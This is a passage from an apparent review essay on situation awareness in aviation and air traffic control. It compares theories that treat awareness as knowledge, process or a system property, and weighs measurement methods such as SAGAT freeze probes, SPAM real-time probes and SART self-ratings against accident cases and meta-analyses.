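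The criticism is much weaker when applied to the 1990 paper. Adams and Pew divided pilots' work into eight categories by its goals rather than by the equipment in use. Reprogramming the flight computer for a new descent counts as planning the route, but trying to work out how to operate the same computer counts as managing equipment, which they considered a diversion from the flight. They also used goals to explain when attention shifts and which task should come first. Goals are therefore a large part of their theory of workload, even though the definition of awareness in terms of the cycle does not mention them.

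Both sides also agree that the knowledge is distinct from the activity that produces it, that each affects the other, and that performance is a poor guide to awareness. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker list definitions of SA by author. Under Adams, Tenney and Pew, they write that good SA contributes to good performance but is not the same thing, and that with automation, performance can be good even when SA is minimal.

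The remaining disagreement is partly about words. If a pilot has a correct belief but has stopped checking it, Endsley would say his SA is good and his situation assessment is poor. Adams, Tenney and Pew would say his awareness is good as a product and poor as a process. Both descriptions convey the same facts. Confusion arises only if someone reports that the pilot's "SA was good" without saying which meaning they intend.

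The two accounts differ more substantially on what belongs in the product. Endsley excludes fairly fixed knowledge such as rules and procedures. For Adams, Tenney and Pew, the product is the active schema, which can include a procedure the pilot is currently using. If a pilot knows that the flaps are retracted but has forgotten that they should be extended by now, he is right about the present state of the airplane, and Endsley would treat the forgotten requirement as something that affects his SA but is not part of it. Adams, Tenney and Pew could count forgetting it as a gap in his awareness.

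They also differ over whether a person's knowledge at a given moment is enough to describe how well that person is keeping up. The pilot who looked north and the one who answered the call had the same beliefs about the terrain, including the same expectation of what lay ahead. Endsley's Level 3 covers that expectation but not whether the person is about to check it. If such facts help predict what pilots will know a minute later, beyond what their present knowledge predicts, there is a good practical reason to measure the cycle as well as the schema. Endsley could accept this result and still call the extra information situation assessment.

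Uhlarik and Comerford object that Adams, Tenney and Pew's approach does not suggest how to measure the state of either the schema or the cycle. This is too harsh on the group's work as a whole, given the proposals in the 1992 report, but it is a serious problem for the 1995 definition, because a researcher who adopts that definition has more to measure than Endsley does. Uhlarik and Comerford also object that psychologists do not understand schemas and semantic memory well, but they say much the same about the concepts in Endsley's model, so the objection gives no reason to prefer her account.

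## Where other theories place the distinction

Most early definitions of SA came from aviation, and they varied widely. In *Can SA Be Defined?* (1994), Cynthia Dominguez collected fifteen of them and asked whether each described a process or a product. Some are easy to classify, such as Whitaker and Klein's "pilot's knowledge about his surroundings", which is a product, and Carroll's "continuous perception of self and aircraft", which sounds like a process.

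Five of the fifteen definitions treat SA as an ability, which is neither a state of knowledge nor a process. Dominguez left the word "ability" out of her own definition because a tired pilot can have the ability and still go a whole flight without achieving SA. She noted that the armed services do care about the ability, since it affects whom they select and how long training takes. Companion and colleagues went further and counted acting on the information as part of SA, so a pilot who understands everything but freezes lacks SA by their definition.

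Dominguez's own definition begins with "continuous extraction of environmental information". The pilot integrates this information into a mental picture, then uses the picture to direct further perception and anticipate events. In this definition, the picture is the product, and extracting, integrating and using the information are parts of the process. She built the definition from themes that appeared in at least three of the fifteen definitions she reviewed, so it reflects what those definitions had in common and can't show which was right. The Air Force report that contains her review doesn't use her definition throughout. In the next paper, Michael Vidulich adopts Carroll's definition and adds that good SA implies "a capability to respond appropriately".

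### Knowledge that assessment produces

Martin Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, defined SA as "what operators know about their immediate situation". He thus treated SA as a product and situation assessment as its cause. He expected that when assessment becomes harder, SA will decline, mental effort will rise, or both. An operator may therefore keep the same SA by working harder, which makes sense only if the work and the knowledge are separate.

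Fracker also distinguished momentary from reflective SA, comparing a general on the battlefield with one in an armchair. The armchair general may reach an accurate and insightful view, but he has had time to think. If a pilot works out the right answer only after a researcher asks, he has shown reflective SA and may have had no momentary SA. Fracker's definition excludes the process of assessment, but a researcher who uses it still needs to know something about how the pilot reached the answer.

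An archived Wikipedia article on situation awareness attributes a different definition to Fracker, also from 1991. This definition describes an activity that begins with "the combining of new information with existing knowledge in working memory" and ends with decisions about what to do. If the attribution is correct, he used the term for both a state of knowledge and an activity within a year.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with cockpit automation, changed their position more clearly. The same article quotes their 1991 definition of SA as the "accessibility of a comprehensive and coherent situation representation", which "recurrent situation assessments" keep up to date. In this definition, assessment updates SA but is not part of it. The word "accessibility" is unusual. For example, a pilot might have heard an hour ago that a runway will close at nine. He would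 give the right time if asked, but he plans a landing for 9:10 without thinking of the closure. He has the knowledge but did not recall it when he needed it. A researcher who asks him about the runway gives him a reminder he did not get during the flight, and may conclude that his SA is good.

By 1995 Sarter and Woods were calling SA "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", as quoted in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a survey of earlier reviews. They too treated SA as a process, but Adams, Tenney and Pew thought the process had a definite structure. If SA is only a label, saying that a pilot lacked it does not identify a separate fault, and an investigator has to find out which activity went wrong. For example, a pilot who misses a change in the autopilot's settings may have been looking elsewhere, or may have looked but misunderstood how the autopilot works.

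### Awareness in relation to a goal

Smith and Hancock (1995), in *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*, rejected the choice between "exclusively knowledge or exclusively process". They thought the dispute reflected general views about how to study behavior and had little to do with SA. Like Adams, Tenney and Pew, they started from the perceptual cycle, but they identified SA with "the invariant at the core" of the cycle, meaning what stays constant while a person's information and actions change.

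Ben, the controller with the climbing freighter, illustrates what Smith and Hancock mean. The altitudes on his screen change every few seconds, and so does what he should do about them, but climb rate, distance and time always determine in the same way whether the two aircraft will be 1,000 feet apart. This relation is a fact about the traffic, but it can guide Ben only if he is sensitive to it. Smith and Hancock called their description of such relations in aviation a "risk space". In *State-of-Science*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues summarize their view as being that SA emerges as the person and the world interact, and is not wholly in either.

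Smith and Hancock also required an external goal, such as the 1,000 feet set by the rules of Ben's job. A controller who watches the traffic closely because he loves airplanes is conscious of it, but his consciousness is SA only if it serves the goal he has been given. Endsley also uses goals to decide which facts are relevant, but in her account goals help shape the knowledge and are not part of what makes it awareness.

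Their definition avoids classifying SA as either knowledge or a process. But two controllers can have the same beliefs about the current traffic and differ in how well they would cope if an aircraft did something new. A researcher can detect that difference only by changing the situation and seeing how they adapt, which makes SA hard to distinguish from skill, although Endsley took care to separate the two.

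### Awareness spread across a cockpit

In the distributed account, which Stanton and colleagues have developed since 2006, SA belongs to a system of people and equipment. They defined SA as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system" and allowed that devices as well as people may hold the knowledge.

They illustrate this with a landing that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described. The crew had to slow the airplane from 245 knots to 227, then 177, 152 and finally 128, and change the shape of the wings at each step. The right speeds depend on the airplane's weight, so the crew can't memorize one set for every landing. Before the descent, a pilot looks them up in a booklet and marks them on the airspeed dial with small movable pointers called speed bugs. The crew then doesn't have to remember the speeds, and probably couldn't state them if a researcher hid the dial and asked.

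Stanton and colleagues ask whether this means the pilots have poor SA. In their view, the pilots know which wing setting comes next, the bugs mark the speed that goes with it, and the cockpit has SA when this information is combined. They call such an exchange a *transaction*. They require the parties to have compatible views, but not the same knowledge. For example, two pilots who hear the same instruction from a controller will use it differently because one is flying and the other is monitoring.

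Descriptions of an accident differ depending on whether SA belongs to a person or to the whole system. In 2009, the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France Flight 447 iced over and sent false data to the cockpit. The autopilot disconnected, the crew did not understand why, and after inappropriate control inputs the airplane stalled and fell into the ocean. The usual account is that the pilot flying lost SA. Stanton and colleagues argue that the whole system lost it, beginning with an exchange between two pieces of equipment. They suspect that people favor the usual account partly because it gives them someone to blame.

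Endsley holds that only people have SA, and objected in 2015 that the distributed view would count SA as good enough if the information was somewhere in the system. On China Airlines Flight 006, the position of the control wheel showed that the autopilot was running out of roll control, but this did not help the captain. Stanton and colleagues need not call that good SA, since they require the right information to reach the right agent at the right time. They could say that the transaction between the autopilot and the captain failed, while Endsley would say that the captain did not know about the problem. Both describe the same events, and either description could lead a designer to add a warning.

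The distributed account also leaves room for the product-process distinction. Its 2006 definition includes both activated knowledge and the "use of appropriate knowledge". An analyst could list what the pilots believe and where the bugs point at a given instant, or record the exchanges between them over the next minute. The account changes who or what has SA, but leaves open whether SA is a state or an activity.

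### Lundberg's combination

Lundberg (2015), in *Situation awareness systems, states and processes*, combined all three ideas: "SA states emerge from processes of exploring situations through SA systems". He tried this out on recordings from a simulated Swedish control tower, where a controller wore gaze-tracking glasses.

In one recording, the controller clears Lufthansa 345 to land. The controller looks only at the airplane's radar label, then the wind display, then along the runway. The controller reads the wind to the pilot while looking at the display, and gives the landing clearance before finishing the scan of the runway. If something had been at the far end, the controller would have had to withdraw the clearance. The landing is still two minutes away, so somebody also has to keep watching the runway.

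The gaze record alone does not show how the controller interpreted the wind. The controller used the information immediately and aloud, so Lundberg could infer that the controller had taken it in. The same inference would be much weaker for someone who looks at a display and says nothing, as people who monitor automation often do.

Lundberg also divides the knowledge differently from Endsley, separating the *frame*, a person's idea of what kind of situation this is, from the *implications* of particular facts within it. If, as Adams and Pew believed, the crew of Northwest Flight 255 took their poor climb for windshear, they had the wrong frame but may have reasoned sensibly within it. Endsley's Level 2 covers both the frame and the reasoning. Lundberg's distinction helps analyze such a mistake, but his framework leaves the meaning of "SA" open. He allows analysts to use the state, the process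 or the system alone, as they need, so a reader still has to check which one an analyst is judging.

The table compares these theories with the two from the earlier sections. Several authors proposed no test of their own, so the last column gives what their definitions imply.

| Theory | What SA is | Where it resides | Is assessment part of it? | What would show it to be lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
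| Endsley | A state of knowledge | A person's mind | No, it produces SA | A false or missing belief about the situation |
| Adams, Tenney and Pew | The state of the active schema, and of the whole perceptual cycle | A person's mind and their search of the environment | Yes | A false expectation, or a failure to check it |
| Dominguez | Extracting and integrating information, and using the resulting picture | A pilot's mind | Yes | An inaccurate picture, or a lapse in updating it |
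| Fracker | "What operators know" | A person's mind | No, it produces SA | A wrong answer, or a right one that took reflection |
| Sarter and Woods, 1991 | "Accessibility" of a situation representation | A person's mind | No, it keeps SA up to date | A relevant fact that does not come to mind when needed |
| Sarter and Woods, 1995 | "Just a label" for several mental activities | A person's mind | Yes | A breakdown in one of the activities |
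| Smith and Hancock | "Externally directed consciousness" | The relation between a person and the environment | Yes, within the cycle | Failure to adapt to something new while pursuing the goal |
| Stanton and colleagues | "Activated knowledge" and its use | A system of people and equipment | Yes, as transactions | Information that does not reach whoever needs it, or incompatible views |
| Lundberg | States that emerge from processes | A system of people, objects and surroundings | Yes | A wrong frame, a missed object or a failed search |

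### Whether knowledge has to mirror the world

Some critics object to scoring a person's knowledge at all. Roel van Winsen and Sidney Dekker argued in 2015 that Endsley's model rests on Descartes' seventeenth-century philosophy, in which the mind is separate from the world and knows it by forming an accurate copy. In their view, calling SA "complete" or "accurate" makes sense only if one accepts this picture. John Flach's *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015) draws a similar contrast between what he calls the dyadic view, in which mind and matter are two distinct systems, and the triadic view, in which they form one system and the mind is a means of adapting to what situations demand. Twenty years earlier, his *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* had stressed that people and their environment together determine what matters.

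Stanton and colleagues add that experts compress what they know, so an expert's good understanding may match the individual facts less closely than a beginner's does. For example, a trainee who has memorized all the landing speeds would do better on a quiz than a captain who relies on the speed bugs, the markers set on the airspeed indicator.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended scoring SA in 2008. They held that SA has a ground truth and that this includes how predicted events turn out. Endsley takes the same position.

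The defenders are right about altitude. If an airliner is at 33,000 feet and its pilot believes it is at 31,000, he is wrong. To say so, a researcher has to assume that the airplane has an altitude regardless of what the pilot thinks, but not that the pilot has a copy of it in his head. Similarly, a person who knows a telephone number need not have something in the head that resembles the number.

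Even when testing a pilot's awareness of altitude, a researcher has to choose which altitude to ask about and how close an answer must be. In cruise, pilots set their altimeters to a standard air pressure, so a reading of 33,000 feet can differ by hundreds of feet from the height above sea level. Over mountains, the height above the ground may matter more. These choices depend on the task, as Flach would expect, but once the researcher has made them, the airplane's position determines whether an answer is correct.

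Judgments of danger are harder to check. Suppose Ben expects the freighter to pass 1,100 feet from the airliner. He calls this dangerous because he does not trust the freighter to hold its climb rate, but a colleague calls it routine. The colleague is right under the rule, which requires 1,000 feet. A panel of experienced controllers might agree with Ben, or might be split.

The outcome doesn't settle whether Ben's answer is true either. If he turns the freighter away, the two aircraft never come close, so a researcher would have to estimate what would have happened if he had done nothing. The researcher could run the traffic through a simulator a thousand times and call the situation dangerous if the aircraft came too close in more than ten runs. Ben's answer could then be true or false, but the researcher would have chosen the threshold of ten rather than found it in the traffic.

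The objection is therefore a good reason for researchers to state their standard when they ask what a situation means, but a much weaker reason to stop asking where things are. It also doesn't favor studying the process instead, because judging whether Ben checked the freighter often enough requires a standard for "enough". The critics rely on ground truth too. When Stanton and colleagues call the data from Flight 447's frozen tubes "spurious", they are comparing the data with the airplane's actual speed.

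## Experiments that test what operators know

A researcher can pause a flight simulator and ask the pilot for the airplane's bank angle, which the investigators of Flight 006 could not do with the captain at 10:14:45. Endsley based the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) on this idea in the late 1980s. Other researchers question people while the task is still running, or ask them to rate their own awareness. These methods can produce different results for the same person, largely because they are based on different ideas of what it means to know something.

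### Stopping the simulation

SAGAT is a *freeze probe*. The researcher stops the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator about the situation. Endsley's paper in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) explains how to run the test.

The researcher first works out the questions from the operator's goals. An air traffic controller wants to keep aircraft apart, so he has to decide whether any two will come too close. For that he needs to know their altitudes, their rates of climb and when their paths will cross, and each of these facts becomes a question. The questions cover what is changing and leave out fixed rules such as the 1,000-foot minimum vertical separation, in line with Endsley's definition.

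Participants first practice with three to five freezes. In the real trials, the researcher stops the simulation at random moments, though never in the first three to five minutes, when they are still forming a picture of the traffic. The screens go blank, and participants answer a random selection of the questions. After a set time, often two minutes, the simulation resumes whether or not they have finished.

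People who can predict a freeze will prepare for it. If they can predict what the questions will be about, they will pay more attention to that and less to everything else, and the researcher may mistake this for better awareness. Asking only about the most urgent matter would also show participants what is urgent, since a controller who has just answered a question about a freighter will look for it as soon as the screen comes back. Endsley therefore has participants answer questions that seem unimportant to them. A question about an aircraft may seem unimportant to someone because they have missed that aircraft.

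The computer records the true values at the moment of the freeze. An experienced observer who can see all the information answers the questions the computer cannot, such as some about meaning. An answer is right if it falls within a set margin, such as 10 miles per hour for an aircraft's speed. Endsley encourages guessing, because people also use experience to fill gaps in ordinary work, and a blank counts as wrong.

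Suppose a researcher freezes the simulation in which Ana and Ben are watching the heavy freighter climb toward the airliner's path.

| Question | Level | Ground truth | Margin | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How high is the freighter? | 1 | 27,000 feet | 300 feet | 27,000 (right) | 27,200 (right) |
| How fast is the airliner? | 1 | 460 knots | 10 knots | 455 (right) | Blank (wrong) |
| Which aircraft does the freighter conflict with? | 2 | The airliner | None | "None" (wrong) | The airliner (right) |
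| How high will the freighter be at the crossing? | 3 | 33,000 feet | 500 feet | 36,000 (wrong) | 33,000 (right) |

Ana gets two out of four and Ben three, but which questions they missed is more informative than their totals. Ana read the screen correctly but misunderstood what it meant, so she missed only the two questions above Level 1. Ben missed a question about a speed he may not have needed to know.

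Four answers are far too few to judge anyone, because each answer is only right or wrong. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers to each question were enough to compare two designs. Suppose a researcher collects 40 answers at each level with an old display and 40 at each level with a new one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 38 right (95%) | 30 right (75%) |
| Level 2 | 30 right (75%) | 30 right (75%) |
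| Level 3 | 16 right (40%) | 24 right (60%) |
| All 120 answers | 84 right (70%) | 84 right (70%) |

The combined scores are identical, but the new display helps people anticipate and makes them worse at reporting details. Researchers should analyze SAGAT by level or by question because a designer would want to know about both effects.

Percentages can also mislead when a question has only a few possible answers. In the same volume, Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø described a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms that asked operators whether readings had risen, fallen or stayed the same. An operator who suspects trouble everywhere will report every real change, along with many that never happened. Collier and Follesø therefore counted both correct reports and false alarms, and used them to calculate how well each operator could tell a change from a steady reading. In one of their studies,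 six participants' scores roughly matched the order of competence the researchers had predicted.

A wrong answer on a freeze probe does not show why the operator was wrong. Charles Billings, who wrote a commentary on the conference, distinguished the awareness operators have from the best awareness possible with the information available. Operators who fall short of that may need better training or clearer displays. If even a perfect observer would answer wrongly, the equipment is not supplying the information. SAGAT scores both as the same error, so a researcher cannot use the score alone to blame the operator.

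### Understanding lost under automation

Testing what people know is especially useful when they have little to do. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored expert rules, made or recommended decisions. They varied how much control the participants kept. When the expert system failed, the participants had to decide for themselves, and low SA was associated with slower decisions.

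While the program worked, good navigation did not show that the participants understood what was happening, just as level flight on autopilot did not show that the captain did. Experimenters can find out who understands a task by asking questions about it, without waiting for a failure.

In Endsley's account of the results, the loss was at Level 2. People working with the automation could still report the basic data, but they understood less well what it meant for their goals. A test with only Level 1 questions would not have detected this loss.

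The result also helps to explain why operators of automated systems lose awareness. They might stop watching, get different feedback from the automation, or take in information without working anything out from it. People who had stopped watching should have done worse on the basic data as well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. They inferred this about situation assessment from a test of the knowledge it produces. A direct record of what the participants were doing would have been stronger evidence.

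In slides from 2000, SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divided the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and working out its state. Poor understanding could slow an operator at the second stage even if an alarm detected the failure. The experiment does not show that awareness was the only thing slowing people down, and a laboratory study provides little evidence about skills that operators lose over years of leaving a task to a machine.

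### Whether people can still remember

Uhlarik and Comerford collected several objections to freeze probes. Fracker, for example, warned that people hold unrehearsed material accurately in working memory for only about two seconds. After that, their reports may be false recollections.

Uhlarik and Comerford report that Endsley tested whether accuracy depended on how much time had passed since the freeze, and found that it did not. In her paper in Garland and Endsley, she wrote that researchers could question people for five or six minutes without memory decay becoming a problem.

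This is a good reply to concerns about long freezes, but it doesn't fully answer Fracker. If people forget something in the first two seconds, it is gone before the first question, and accuracy may then stay level at whatever remains. Adams and Pew's point that connected facts are easier to remember supports Endsley's case, and her later review of the research found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. If SAGAT mainly measured working memory capacity, people with more of it should score higher.

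Participants may also work out an answer only after the screen goes blank, and the researcher would then mistake what Fracker called reflective SA for momentary SA. Sarter and Woods warned that the question itself can act as a reminder, as it would for the pilot who forgot the runway closure. Random timing does not prevent this, because the reminder is in the question. Selcon, Taylor and Koritsas worried instead that people may use knowledge they cannot report. A freeze probe can therefore make someone's working awareness look better or worse than it is, and the size of either error probably depends on the question.

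### Whether the test disturbs the task

Interrupting people might change how they work. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) reported two studies of the freeze method's validity and intrusiveness and concluded that the interruptions did not interfere with normal performance. She then asked whether the threat of a freeze alone would change pilots' behavior, and described the results in Garland and Endsley.

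Six experienced former military pilots each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled enemy aircraft. In five missions, they knew the researcher would not freeze the simulation. In the other ten, they knew a freeze was possible, and the researcher stopped the simulation for two minutes in half of those. The pilots shot down almost the same number of aircraft in all three conditions. They died slightly more often when they had been warned of a possible freeze that did not occur, but the difference was not statistically significant. They said afterwards that the warnings had made no difference to them.

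Endsley concluded that SAGAT does not intrude on performance, but her study is weak evidence for so general a claim. Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the statistical analysis treated the 90 missions as independent although each pilot had flown 15 of them. She also measured performance, which by her own argument is a poor guide to awareness. A pilot could start memorizing altitudes for the test and still shoot down as many aircraft as before, and his SAGAT score would overstate what he normally knows.

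Researchers can rarely freeze a task outside a simulator. Endsley suggested that a researcher might question one pilot in flight while another flew the airplane, but only with extreme caution. Other researchers recorded events in a nuclear control room and showed the tapes to people who had not been there, pausing to ask questions. Endsley noted that a person who passively watches a situation may not have the same SA as someone working in it.

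### Asking with the displays visible

A pilot who relies on speed bugs rather than memory scores worse on a freeze probe. Francis Durso, a psychologist who studied air traffic controllers, and his colleagues developed a test that avoids this problem, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). In this *real-time probe*, the task continues and the displays stay on while the researcher asks one question at a time and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. Most people can eventually find the right answer with the information in view, so much of the interest is in how long they take.

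SPAM's real-time probes reflect a different idea of knowledge from freeze probes. Suppose a controller does not remember an aircraft's altitude but knows exactly where to look for it. A freeze probe would record a missing or wrong answer, while a real-time probe may record a fast, correct one. Supporters of SPAM would say that the controller is well informed, because he doesn't have to memorize what he can read on the screen. This is close to Sarter and Woods's 1991 definition of SA as accessible knowledge. Endsley would say that he does not know the altitude but is good at situation assessment.

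The gap matters if the display fails or the controller has no time to look, and the fast answer is a better guide to ordinary work. But a real-time probe can hide the kind of failure that most concerns people who study overseers. If someone had asked the captain of Flight 006 for his bank angle, he could have glanced at the attitude indicator and answered correctly in a second or two. He would have scored well on a fact he was not monitoring, and the question might have prevented the accident.

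Response time is also hard to interpret. Suppose Ben, Carla and Dev each take three seconds to say which aircraft will leave their airspace next.

| Controller | Finishing another task | Searching the screen | Working out the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2.0 seconds | 0 seconds | 1.0 second | 3.0 seconds |
| Carla | 0 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Dev | 0 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

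Ben, Carla and Dev each take three seconds to answer, but the delay reflects workload for Ben, comprehension for Carla and search for Dev. Ben already knows the answer but is busy. Carla knows where to look but has to think about what she sees. Dev has to search, but understands the situation as soon as he finds the right label.

SPAM partly solves this problem because the researcher first asks whether the person is ready and starts timing only when they accept the question. This reduces Ben's time to one second. Carla and Dev still look the same, and a researcher would need something like an eye tracker to tell them apart.

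Controllers who can choose when to accept a question will tend to do so when traffic is light, so the researcher learns least about the busy moments when they are most likely to lose track. Accepting a question also doesn't clear their minds of other work. Endsley's review found that SPAM scores were related to workload, and that some people sacrificed accuracy for speed.

### What the pooled studies count

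In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) examined 243 studies to compare SAGAT, SPAM and their variants. She mainly compared their *sensitivity*, meaning the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in SA that the theory predicted, for example between two displays or between novices and experts.

| Measure | Sensitivity |
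|---|---|
| SAGAT, all 152 studies | 85.5% |
| SAGAT, the 64 studies that used it as intended | 94% |
| Other real-time probes | 73% |
| SPAM | 64% |

SAGAT's sensitivity of 94% means that about 60 of 64 studies found an expected difference between groups or conditions. It does not mean that SAGAT will catch 94% of an operator's false beliefs.

In the 64 studies, researchers froze the scenario, used adequate samples and analyzed the answers by level or by question. In other studies, they asked questions only at the end, stopped the simulation just once or twice, or added all the answers together. The remaining 88 studies have a sensitivity of about 80%, so doing the test properly seems to help. Some of the improvement would occur with any measure, though, because larger samples make real differences easier to detect.

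Analyzing each question separately also raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. With ten unrelated questions and the usual 5% risk of a false positive on each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. A study that counted a difference on any question as a success, without correcting for the number of questions, would make the measure look more sensitive than it is.

A deeper limitation is that the figure is valid only if the predicted difference exists. If a designer wrongly expects a new display to improve awareness, a test that correctly shows no improvement counts as a failure. Studies that find no difference are also less likely to be published in a journal, which would raise the apparent sensitivity of every measure.

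A 2026 meta-review searched five databases up to February 2025 and found 14 systematic reviews, covering at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring SA. It judged SAGAT to have the strongest evidence of validity and recommended it as current best practice. It also noted that the evidence in SAGAT's favor came from reviews by Endsley, who devised the method. This is less of a concern because she was summarizing more than 200 studies by many different researchers. But she chose how to classify and filter them, and the meta-review cites a warning by Bakdash and colleagues that selecting statistically significant results can exaggerate how well a test predicts performance.

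There is much less evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, a statistic for how consistently the questions measure the same thing ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low consistency may not be a defect in SAGAT, since a person can know an airplane's altitude without knowing its speed, but it is another reason to be careful with a single combined score.

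Every review in the set used Endsley's three-level definition, and researchers often validate other measures by checking whether they agree with SAGAT. A good measure of how actively operators check their instruments may disagree with SAGAT because it measures the process of assessment, while SAGAT measures the resulting knowledge. That disagreement would be a reason to doubt the new measure only if SA means knowledge.

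Researchers also disagree about which probe is more disruptive. Endsley reported problems with intrusiveness in 40% of the SPAM studies that examined it. The meta-review puts the counts at six of 15 studies for SPAM and none of 11 for SAGAT. It also cites a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT, and a healthcare review that warned that freezes might affect performance and SA itself.

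Part of the conflict is about what "intrusive" means. Endsley looked for effects on performance and workload, while some critics worry about changes in awareness or interruptions to dangerous work. A freeze stops the task while the person answers questions, whereas a real-time probe such as SPAM makes them answer while they work. SPAM could therefore interfere more with performance, even though it seems less of an interruption. The meta-review concluded that researchers still do not know whether freezing a task changes the awareness they are trying to measure.

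Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. According to the meta-review's discussion, SAGAT was the better predictor, but this does not match her summary.

### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is the most common self-rating. After a task, people rate how demanding the situation was (Demand), how much attention they had for it (Supply) and how well they understood it (Understanding). The score is Understanding plus Supply minus Demand. SART includes no factual questions about the situation.

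The formula lowers the awareness score when a situation is demanding, so two controllers with equally accurate knowledge will get different scores if one has a harder shift and says so. People also cannot report what they do not know they have missed. The flight engineer on Flight 006 mistakenly believed all four engines had failed, and if he was confident, he could have given himself a high rating for understanding.

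According to the 2026 meta-review, most studies found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores, although a few found moderate ones. SART ratings correlated with workload, and self-rated awareness correlated with confidence. One study separated confidence from accuracy by asking people factual questions and then how sure they were of each answer. Higher SART scores were associated with greater confidence but lower accuracy. People may also rate their awareness more highly when a task has gone well, even if it went well by luck.

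Researchers still use SART to measure awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people supervised a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on the one they were supervising. Participants learned of the hazards from screens, a vest that vibrated to indicate direction, or both. They rated their SA with SART after every trial.

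Wang and colleagues reported significantly lower situation awareness with the drone than with the car. The average ratings show where the difference came from. For the trials with screens only, the table lists each average multiplied by its number of questions.

| Part of the SART score | Car | Drone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (3 questions) | 14.97 | 12.90 | −2.07 |
| Supply (4 questions) | 18.00 | 20.36 | +2.36 |
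| Demand (3 questions, subtracted) | −11.70 | −17.28 | −5.58 |
| Overall "SA" | 21.27 | 15.98 | −5.29 |

Participants felt they understood the drone's situation less well but reported supplying more attention, and these changes roughly cancel out. Almost the whole drop comes from their finding the drone more demanding. In all six combinations of vehicle and interface, people who reported higher Demand also reported higher workload on a separate questionnaire, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

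The same problem affects the finding that the vest improved SA. For the drone, the average score rose from 15.98 with screens alone to 21.52 with the vest alone. About 3.3 of those 5.5 points came from lower ratings of Demand. Across both vehicles, people did not rate their understanding significantly higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. The vest may well have made the job feel easier, but a person who misread a vibration while the screens were off would have had no way to discover the mistake, and so no reason to lower their rating.

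Wang and colleagues knew that SART overlaps with workload, so they analyzed its three parts separately. They considered freeze probes impractical for such short trials. But their participants also told the experimenter how many hazards there were, where they were and in what order they came. The simulator's program set all of these facts, so the researchers could have checked the reports against it without freezing the simulation, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for them.

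Self-ratings are still useful because they show what people think they know. An overseer who knows he has lost track of the situation can slow down or ask for help, while one who is wrong and confident will probably do neither. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs both a self-rating and a test of knowledge.

### Awareness and performance

People who score better on SA also tend to perform tasks better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Ergonomics*, found a moderate positive association across 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. Of the seven possible influences on SA it examined, task type was the most strongly associated with SA.

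By a common convention, a moderate correlation is around 0.3, which would account for about 9% of the variation in performance. Much of the rest could come from skill, equipment and luck. This fits Endsley's view that awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The link between awareness and performance also varies between fields. In the sport studies covered by the 2026 meta-review, SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because an athlete who reads the game perfectly may still be too slow.

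The way researchers measure awareness can create part of its correlation with performance. People who rate their own awareness after succeeding at a task may give higher ratings because they succeeded, so the ratings would correlate with performance even if awareness had contributed nothing. A freeze probe during the task is less prone to this bias because participants don't yet know the outcome.

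When operators oversee automation, a weak correlation between situation awareness and performance may be poor evidence of how much awareness matters, because attentive and inattentive operators get nearly the same results until the automation fails.

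## Studies that record how operators assess a situation

In their 1992 report for NASA, Tenney and colleagues proposed ways to observe how pilots keep track of a simulated flight. A researcher could plant misleading indicators, such as a reading that points to the wrong fault, and see how long the crew believes them. The researcher could also interrupt pilots during a task to see whether they return to it, and record what information they request and where they look.

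Misleading indicators and interruptions make assessment harder, so lapses that are rare in ordinary flying can happen within an hour. Requests and eye movements show how a pilot searches for information. For Adams, Tenney and Pew, they are evidence about part of SA, because looking and asking are the exploration in the perceptual cycle. For Endsley, they are evidence of situation assessment, and a researcher still has to infer what the pilot knows. Billings, in his commentary for Garland and Endsley, thought that SA could not be measured because it was an abstraction, but that researchers could measure both the processes of acquiring it and the resulting state of awareness.

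### What asking shows

In a simulator study reported in 1990, Judith Orasanu found that only half the crews asked for the information that would have warned them of a weather closure.

Requesting information takes effort, so a crew that does so probably thinks the answer could matter. A request also shows that the crew has noticed a gap in what it knows, which most of a researcher's factual questions would not reveal. And a researcher can log a request without giving the crew a hint, whereas asking these crews whether the weather might close an airport would have prompted them to check.

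The evidence is strongest about the crews that did not ask. If they had no other way to learn of the closure, they could not have known about it. The crews that asked had the information, but may not have worked out what it meant for their plans.

Counting requests would be a poor way to score awareness, because a crew may ask for little when it already knows a lot, a confused crew may ask for a great deal, and some crews check the weather out of habit. Orasanu's measure avoids much of this problem because it concerns one piece of information that mattered to every crew.

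If the weather had unexpectedly stayed good, the crews that never asked about it would have been right to believe that they could land. A test of that belief would have found no error, but the record of their requests would still have shown that they never checked.

### Controllers who were told something false

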